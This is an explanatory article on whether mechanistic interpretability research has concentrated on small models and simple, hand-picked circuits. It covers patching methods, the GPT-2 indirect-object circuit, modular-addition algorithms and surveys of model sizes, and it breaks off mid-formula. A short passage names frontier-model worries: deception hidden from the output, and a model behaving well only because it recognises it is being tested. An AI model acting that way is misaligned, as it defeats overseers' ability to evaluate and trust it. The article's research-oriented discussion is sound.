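# Has mechanistic interpretability concentrated on small models and hand-picked circuits?

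## What does it mean to explain a neural network, and what is the complaint?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal components and their interactions. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose parameters, often billions of numbers, are set by an automatic training procedure rather than by a programmer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. The parameters come without labels or a manual, so anyone with access can run the network and record its outputs but can't look up why it produced them.

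Testing a network from the outside still teaches a good deal, and it is fast and needs few resources. But a finite set of test questions does not determine the mechanism behind the answers. Two networks could give the same answers to every question in the set, compute them differently, and give different answers to the next question. A mechanistic explanation names the parts that produce a behaviour and describes what each one computes. It also has to predict what will happen when someone interferes with those parts, so it can be checked.

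### How a transformer predicts the next word

Most of this research is about the transformer, the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which is higher for tokens more likely to come next. To produce a longer answer, the model adds a new token to the text and repeats the step.

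Inside the model, every token starts as a vector, a list of numbers: hundreds of them in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this passage on which much later work relies. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so what travels through the model is a running sum, the residual stream. Written out for layer $\ell$, with a rescaling step left aside, it is

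$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are the contributions of the two parts of each layer. The numbers that appear along the way are the model's activations. They change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed.

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one through two separable operations, assigning a weight to each earlier position and copying some of the information there. Without heads, a transformer could use only the current token, so it could at best learn which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

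The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that turns negative values into zero. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed pattern by the result and adds it to the stream. Researchers have linked MLP layers to retrieving facts.

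After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into scores. Because that vector is a sum, an analyst can separate its terms and measure how much a particular head or MLP layer added to a particular word's score.

### Features and circuits

Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later reaches "Ada" again. Even very small transformers can learn to raise the score of "Lovelace" at that point, using two attention heads. A head in an early layer copies onto each token some information about the token before it, so the residual stream at "Lovelace" contains a pattern meaning roughly "preceded by Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer matches the current token against those patterns, puts most of its weight on "Lovelace", and raises that word's score. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads (2022)* calls the later head an induction head and identifies such heads with repeated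 sequences of random tokens, where no knowledge of language could help. Elhage and colleagues had found them only in models with at least two attention layers, as one would expect if the later head depends on the earlier head's output.

The pattern for "preceded by Ada" is a feature, a direction or unit in a network's activations proposed to stand for one concept. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a subset of a network's components proposed as the mechanism for one behaviour. Both terms come from earlier work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how units for wheels and windows in a vision network called InceptionV1 feed into a unit for cars, and argued that one could read such algorithms off the weights.

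Both definitions include the word "proposed" because an explanation starts as a hypothesis. A researcher looks at activations or weights and suggests that a certain direction represents a concept, or that certain heads do a particular job, and the suggestion then has to be tested.

### Testing by interference

In ablation, the simplest test, the researcher replaces a component's activation with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. The result can be hard to interpret because a single activation may hold several kinds of information. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations on that prompt reflect that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If zeroing an activation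 spoils the answer, losing any of this information could be the reason.

Activation patching narrows this down by using two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and, partway through, overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single MLP layer, with the saved version, leaving everything else unchanged. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating the swap for every layer maps where that information is. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian prompt about the Colosseum would instead map where the model represents the language of the text.

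The direction of the swap also matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". When activations from the "Nobel Peace" run are patched into a run on random words, the neuron's activation alone restores "Prize", but the head's alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who stopped there would report a circuit containing only the neuron. Patching from the random words into the "Nobel Peace" run instead breaks the answer whether the head or the neuron is patched. Roughly, restoring a behaviour tests whether a component is sufficient for it, and breaking the behaviour tests whether the component is necessary.

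Researchers test a whole circuit in the same way. They replace the activations of everything outside it with activations from a different prompt and measure how much of the behaviour survives. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. The results from all these tests depend on the prompts used. Swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but will miss any component that prepares the model to answer with a country, because both prompts require it equally.

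### When neurons do not match concepts

Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and concluded that most were understandable, but they also showed one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. They make circuits hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, that single connection could represent 25 possible relations between them.

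The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use those directions to store extra features, with some interference between them. Barez and colleagues still call this a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need.

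If features do overlap, one might try to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $D$ the dictionary and $z$ the strength of each feature. The left-hand term penalises errors in the copy. The right-hand term penalises strong or numerous features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a name. The copy is never perfect, and what it misses belongs to the unexplained remainder: the part of a model's activations or behaviour that an explanation does not account for.

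Two simpler tools, probes and steering, start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to change the model's behaviour. For example, researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but weaker evidence that it fully explains refusal.

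### The complaint

A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and asks if he is sure he dropped them there. The man says he dropped them in the park, but the light is better here.

The complaint against mechanistic interpretability is that it studies what is easiest to study. *Unboxing the Black Box (2025)*, a review of the field, describes the research as limited to toy models or small fragments of larger networks, and warns that this narrow scope can produce "cherry-picked" achievements. The complaint combines four claims: that researchers study models that are too small, set them tasks that are too simple, publish selected examples, and ignore the rest. These claims often appear together, but each needs its own evidence because any one could be true while the others are false.

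One part of the complaint is about model size. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and mostly without MLPs, and contrasted them with GPT-3, a large language model with 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers. They chose small models hoping to find patterns that would also apply to bigger ones, and they called the missing MLPs a major weakness of the work. Their hope can be tested. If the same mechanisms turn up in large models, or the same methods work there, then starting small was ordinary scientific practice. Some researchers who study circuits share the worry about size. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models (2023)* calls it "a major concern" that studying small models and toy tasks might not lead to a better understanding of networks in general.

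Task simplicity is a separate issue from model size, because researchers can give a very large model a very easy task. Two of the field's standard examples are indirect object identification (working out that Mary receives the milk when John gives it away) and modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). Each has a single correct next token. This suits most current methods for finding circuits, which, according to Barez and colleagues, explain the production of one specific token. They say it remains hard to identify and summarise the computation behind a behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. Testing this claim would require applying the methods to progressively longer and messier tasks.

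The claim about selection concerns which results get published. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's problems. They say papers often report results on carefully chosen examples, or on abilities where a method does well, and may leave out failures and any count of how many cases the method covers. A clear example is a reasonable choice for an illustration, but it misleads readers who take it for a typical case. Olah and colleagues cautioned that their own essay might be giving "an overly rosy picture" just before they introduced a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Random sampling would show how often features or circuits are as tidy as the published ones.

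Another complaint is that the explanations are incomplete. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to account for. Nobody disputes that a remainder exists, but critics still need to show that it matters. It might, because a component that does nothing on ordinary prompts and a great deal on rare ones would hardly affect an average. A complete account of a tiny network would avoid this objection but still face the one about size.

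On the other side of the comparison are frontier models, the most capable of their time and usually closed to outside inspection, and the behaviour that worries people about them. Planning means that a model works towards something it will produce many tokens later. Deception means that its output misrepresents what its internal states indicate. Evaluation awareness means that it recognises it is being tested. None of these is easy to isolate with a matched pair of prompts. Replacing the Louvre with the Colosseum while keeping the rest of a sentence the same is much easier than writing two situations that differ only in whether the model is deceiving someone.

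Looking inside the model would also be most useful in these cases. Barez and colleagues say mechanistic methods are most needed for tasks such as detecting intentions hidden from the output, including deception, and providing guarantees that hold on untested inputs. Evaluation awareness increases the need, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason, and more tests of the same sort would not reveal this.

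## What did the best-known circuits explain?

A circuit is easiest to find when the task has a short answer that a researcher can score, a matching prompt that removes only the information of interest, and a solution that a person could work out before examining the model. The field's two standard examples met all three conditions. They were a language model that completes a sentence with the right name and a tiny transformer that adds numbers like hours on a clock.

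### A name at the end of a sentence

GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain how it does this. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Earlier work had mostly explained simple behaviour in small models or described larger models only in general terms. As far as the researchers knew, this was the largest attempt yet to trace a language model's natural behaviour from input to output.

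They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random places, objects and names, the names coming from a list of 100 English first names. Every inserted word was a single token, so a given role always fell at the same position within a template. Their measure was the logit difference, "logit" being the technical name for the score a model gives a token:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

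The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to Mary being about 35 times as likely as John. The right name scored above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because much of the rest went to other words that could follow "to". The logit difference ignores those words, so the circuit explains why the model outputs Mary rather than John, but not why it outputs a name at all. Some failures also don't show in the average. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports that in a run over some 9 million sentences built from the same templates and words, the model failed for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa.

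The contrast prompt was easy to write. Using three different names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Simon gave a drink to", keeps the grammar but removes the clue, because no name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues called these ABC sentences. A person can also guess the algorithm, which is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers gave this as a reason for choosing the task, which they wrote "is linguistically meaningful and admits an interpretable algorithm".

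### Tracing the circuit backwards

Overwriting one head's output, as ordinary activation patching does, also changes every later head that takes it as input, and the researcher can't tell which of them carried the effect. Wang and colleagues therefore devised path patching, which tests one connection at a time. To test the connection from head A to head B, the researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the matching ABC sentence, and save the activations from both.
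2. Run the IOI sentence again with A set to its ABC activation and all other heads frozen at their IOI activations. The input to B now differs only by what A contributes without passing through another head. Save it.
3. Run the IOI sentence once more, give B the saved input, and let everything after B respond. If the logit difference falls sharply, the connection matters.

The researchers began at the output and worked towards the input. They patched the direct connection from each head to the final scores and found three heads, all in the last few layers, whose removal lowered the logit difference most. These heads put an average of 59% of their attention weight on Mary. To check whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each would output if it put all its weight on a given name. That name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared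 with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

The researchers next investigated why the name movers attended to "Mary" rather than "John". They used path patching on the part of the name movers' input that sets the attention weights, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0). Patching all four shifted the name movers' attention back to the first "John". These four heads depended on others that are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. The researchers continued in this way, added some heads that appeared only after further tests, and ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

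| Class | Heads | Where active | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" onto that word |
| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | Put weight on the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Find the same position by matching the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The last word | Fetch that information and turn the name movers away from "John" |
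| Name mover | 3 | The last word | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The last word | Lower the score of the name they put weight on |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The last word | Mostly take over name copying when the name movers are gone |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, John. From the guessed algorithm one might expect these heads to pass on the name, but they mostly pass on a position. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which the two kinds of information pointed to different people, and patched the S-inhibition heads with activations from them. The results fitted

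$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ does the same for the name (with 0 for an unrelated name). Reversing both took the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured John about as strongly as it had favoured Mary. Here the experiment corrected a detail that nobody could have settled from the algorithm alone.

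*Interpretability in the Wild* also found parts that the algorithm doesn't need. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They classed eight of these as backup name movers, using a 2% cut-off that they described as arbitrary, and the eight behaved in several different ways. The abstract of an earlier workshop version counted 28 heads in the circuit instead of 26, so the choice of which heads to include depended partly on the researchers' judgement. They had no firm explanation for the negative name movers, but speculated that these heads hedge the model's prediction, which would reduce the penalty for a confident mistake.

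Much of GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is unnecessary for the task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), a model trained only on IOI achieved perfect accuracy with a single layer and two attention heads. GPT-2 small's circuit is presumably so much larger partly because the model learned from ordinary text and uses its heads for many things at once.

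### Three scores for a circuit

Wang and colleagues then proposed three criteria that are still in use for evaluating how good an explanation is, and applied them to their own. All three use $F(C)$, the average logit difference on IOI sentences after the researcher knocks out every head in the full model $M$ that is outside the circuit $C$. To knock out a head, the researcher replaces its activation with its average over ABC sentences from the same template, which keeps the grammatical information and removes the clue.

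Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ should be small.}$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, and so people usually quote the circuit's faithfulness as 87%.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model contains two identical circuits side by side, either of which can do the job. A researcher who finds one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness guards against this by requiring the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage:

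$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C,$$

where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the parts in $K$. In the example, let $K$ be the circuit that the researcher found. Removing it leaves nothing of $C$, while the model carries on with the twin, and the gap is large.

Minimality checks for parts that don't belong. For every part $v$ of the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other parts for which removing $v$ as well makes a difference:

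$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ should be large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}.$$

The set $K$ is there because of the backups, whose removal has little effect while the name movers are still working.

Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low enough to pass a head whose effect was about 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit did worse on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps between the circuit and the model. But when the researchers searched for bad cases by adding one head to $K$ at a time, they found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the behaviour itself. Most of the subsets responsible made no sense as groups.

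Faithfulness alone proves little, as a comparison in the same paper shows. A simplified circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backups, the negative name movers and a few others, came within 0.1 of the full model. That was closer than the 26-head circuit came, and only the completeness tests gave a reason to prefer the larger circuit.

The explanation also left out most of the MLPs' work. Wang and colleagues let all MLPs run normally. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of these later MLPs together destroyed the behaviour. So the circuit describes how information about names travels between positions, but leaves a necessary part of the computation unexplained.

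The circuit did let Wang and colleagues predict that, if the model relies on spotting the duplicated name, duplicating the other name should confuse it. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces the two people and the one in which John gives something away. The model then wrongly scored John above Mary 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found such examples without the circuit, given enough effort, and later researchers have put the circuit through harder tests.

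### Repeats, years and argument names

Induction heads, four of which appear in the table, were already familiar. The usual test for them is a repeated string of random tokens, which is even cleaner than IOI because the answer is one token, a string with no repetition serves as the contrast, and the algorithm is plain copying. Wang and colleagues ran this test with 100 random tokens to confirm that they had found such heads in GPT-2 small, and two of their four candidates were among the five heads that fitted the pattern best. Inside the IOI circuit, however, these heads supply a position to the S-inhibition heads instead of copying the next word to the output, so a label that fits a head on one kind of text may describe only part of what it does.

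Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, applied path patching to sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. The total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones was 81.7%. They also made contrast sentences in which the starting year ends in 01, so almost every continuation is valid. They found attention heads that carry the starting year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs of the last four layers raise the scores of later years. When everything outside this circuit received the 01 sentences, the probability difference was still 72.7%, or 89.5% of the original.

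The researchers were open about fitting the task to the model. GPT-2 small is weak at mathematics, so they set out to "craft a simple task" that would bring out a mathematical behaviour. They had to avoid every year that the model represents as one token, such as 1700, which ruled out the whole twentieth century. Unlike IOI, though, the task allows many right answers, and the study focused mainly on the MLPs.

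*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes how a model predicts the next argument name in a docstring, the text inside a Python function that describes what the function does and lists its arguments. The names usually follow the same order as in the function's first line, so the next one is easy to predict, and changing the names in the first line gives a prompt for comparison. The mechanism has three levels of attention heads that feed into one another, including one head that does different things in different parts of the prompt. The circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance, even though the model had only four layers and no MLPs.

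### Addition on a circle

The IOI circuit explains one of the thousands of behaviours that GPT-2 small must have. The other standard example is a network trained on a single task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. Each input is two numbers and an equals sign, and the answer is one token. The network starts with no information about the order of the numbers, so 5 and 6 are just two different symbols.

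The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but failed on the others. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking. To learn what had changed, the researchers had to find out how the trained network adds.

It turned out to use trigonometry. Write $p$ for the modulus. The embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector, places every number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the coordinates

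$$\cos(w_k a),\ \sin(w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

Adding numbers now amounts to adding angles, and once the total passes $p$ it comes round to the start by itself. Write $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the angles of the two numbers. The attention heads and the MLP combine the coordinates according to the school identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
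$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

For each candidate answer $c$, the last part of the network then compares the resulting angle with the angle of $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

The score of $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies in use.

For example, if $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, the ordinary sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. On the circle with $k = 1$, each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 102.9, the position of 2. The identities give the same result using only sines and cosines: $(-0.223)(-0.901) - (-0.975)(-0.434) = -0.223$, the cosine of 102.9 degrees.

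For $c = 2$ we have $a + b - c = 7$, and $\cos(2\pi k \cdot 7/7) = \cos(2\pi k) = 1$ for every whole number $k$. The right answer is at the top of every wave. A wrong answer may be fairly high on one wave, but then it is low on another:

| $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
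| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

For every wrong answer, the cosines for $k = 1, 2, 3$ sum to −0.5. The angles for $k = 0, 1, \ldots, 6$ are spread evenly round the circle, so their cosines sum to 0. The $k = 0$ term is always 1, so the other six sum to −1. Because $k$ and $7 - k$ have the same cosine, the terms for $k = 1, 2, 3$ make up half of that sum, or −0.5.

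The trained network used only five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With so few, the cancellation is inexact but good enough. An answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998 with $k = 14$ alone, almost as high as the right answer, but −0.990 with $k = 35$. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which analyses similar two-layer networks throughout training, describes the procedure as majority voting among frequencies.

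Nanda and colleagues gave several kinds of evidence for their account. The embedding contained almost nothing except waves at six frequencies, including the five key ones. Cosines of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss (the error that training minimises) by only 3%. Removing the five key frequencies from the scores made the network do worse than random guessing. Removing everything else from the scores cut the loss by 70%, so the parts that the explanation left out were slightly harming performance. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used the same method with different frequencies.

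This is much stronger support than the IOI circuit had. The researchers tracked how well the network did with the key frequencies alone, and showed that the trigonometric mechanism had been growing for thousands of passes before test accuracy jumped. The jump came as the network shed what it had memorised. Judging by test accuracy alone, the mechanism would have seemed to appear suddenly. They also said that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures applied only to small networks on this one task. The work does not settle whether large language models add in a similar way.

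### Clocks and pizzas

Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called Nanda and colleagues' method the "clock" and reported that very similar networks use a different one. The clock requires multiplying coordinates, which attention can do because a head multiplies what it copies by an attention weight. Zhong and colleagues removed this option by fixing the attention weights at a constant value, and the networks still learned to add perfectly.

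These networks average the two points instead of adding their angles. With $p = 7$, the pairs 5 + 4, 6 + 3 and 1 + 1 all make 2, and the midpoints of all three lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each answer has its own line, and the network only has to work out which one the midpoint is nearest to, much as one might ask which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. The scores become

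$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 6 + 3, so on this circle the network gets a much weaker signal for the second sum, although both sums have the same answer. With a clock, the signal would be equally strong for both. In a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the scores on each isolated circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

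Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one method to the other by varying how much of the normal attention they kept. The boundary was fairly sharp and also depended on the network's width. Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, only 34% arranged the numbers on circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis. So even on a toy task, the published algorithms describe a selected set of networks, those whose geometry was easiest to recognise.

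Later work cast doubt on the clock itself. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one procedure. The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons with a common frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one in every set. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each design and found that those with normal attention and those with constant attention had learned nearly the same thing. Even the trained "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published showed the filled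 disc of a pizza at the input to its MLP neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

The ablations by Nanda and colleagues still show that the network uses those frequencies and little else. The dispute is about how the network combines the numbers along the way, and how alike two computations must be to count as one algorithm. Reaching this point took nearly three years, even though this is perhaps the most closely studied network in the field and researchers could inspect every parameter and test every possible input. The older account remains in use. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which builds an artificial two-language version of the task, takes the clock as its starting point and calls the network "well-understood".

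Modular addition suits this research for the same reasons as IOI. The answer is one token, changing one number makes a contrast, and mathematicians have long described this kind of arithmetic as rotation. Researchers relied heavily on that description to find the clock. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) notes that they had to hypothesise the mechanism beforehand, design probes to look for it and check the circuit by hand.

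With multiplication modulo a prime, a wrong guess made the network look harder to interpret. Researchers analysed it with the waves that had worked for addition and found nearly all frequencies in use, which suggested that it had learned something different. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of waves. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Sorting the numbers by exponent revealed a few clean waves in a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, and the algorithm was again addition on a circle.

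## How concentrated is the research, and what do critics say is wrong with that?

The best available count of what interpretability researchers study covers models but not tasks. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 411 works cited in a survey of the field and kept the 184 that ran experiments on the internals of open-weight transformers, whose parameters anyone can download. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, even the largest model scored below 40%.

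The gap in size also grew. In 2019 and 2020, the median openly released language model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in the research papers. In 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures probably understate how much of the work happened on small models. A paper that did nearly everything on GPT-2 small and ran one check on a model with 7 billion parameters would count as a 7-billion-parameter paper. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also left out papers that used only custom models, such as the tiny networks trained on modular addition. The sample is also limited because it comes from one survey's citations and covers interpretability in general rather than circuits alone.

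More capable open models existed by then, so a shortage of them can't be the whole explanation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect engineering barriers. A well-equipped lab can study a model with 70 billion parameters, but one with 530 billion needs a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over many machines, before any experiment starts. (They had a remedy to offer, a shared service that runs researchers' experiments on very large models.)

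Other sciences also lag behind the frontier. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average model developers built in 2024 was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists used. A chemist who uses an old model as a tool may lose little, but interpretability researchers study the model itself, and what they find in an old one may not hold for its successors.

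Some researchers studied bigger models. A team at Google DeepMind examined Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, in 2023, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found work on two open models with 34 and 72 billion. Their count stops in 2024, so it can't show how much the rest of the field moved to larger models as better open ones appeared. *Modelpedia* (2026), an automated catalogue of 1,026 findings about AI models, covers later work, mostly papers from a large machine learning conference in 2025. The most common language models in it were from the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. But it is weak evidence about circuit research, because those families contain models of very different sizes and the catalogue includes every kind of study, even those that only test a model's behaviour from the outside.

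Barez and colleagues describe a trade-off between methods in which probes need little computing power but are coarse, while finding circuits can take more than is practical for a frontier model. One current approach to finding circuits first trains a relative of the sparse autoencoder to stand in for the model's MLP layers. That training can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. A paper about a 70-billion-parameter model may therefore contain a probe or a steering experiment but no circuit.

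### The same few tasks

The evidence that research has concentrated on particular tasks is indirect. Some of it comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing mechanistic methods. It includes IOI and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits because researchers had studied both heavily, and two multiple-choice tasks because researchers had mostly neglected them. One of these asks trivial questions about colours, such as what colour a box is after stating that the box is brown. The other is ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that developers commonly use to test their models. Mueller and colleagues described theirs as the first causal study of how language models answer ARC questions. They also warned that a field that keeps returning to the same tasks may be making progress only on those tasks.

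They chose four open models to cover a range of sizes, families and abilities, and to include some that other researchers had already studied closely. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Parameters | IOI | Colour questions | Addition | Subtraction | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
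| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |

GPT-2 small can do only one of these tasks. Researchers can't study how a model adds if it can't add, so those who use only GPT-2 small are limited to IOI and similar tasks. Mueller and colleagues also note that such a weak model may work in a qualitatively different way from larger ones.

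A benchmark steers later work through its scoring as well as its tasks. One half of MIB tests methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness as the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit recovers:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that does nothing scores 0, and one that matches the model scores 1. Because the result depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows, Mueller and colleagues have each method propose circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They then compute two areas, where $k$ is the share of connections kept:

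$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

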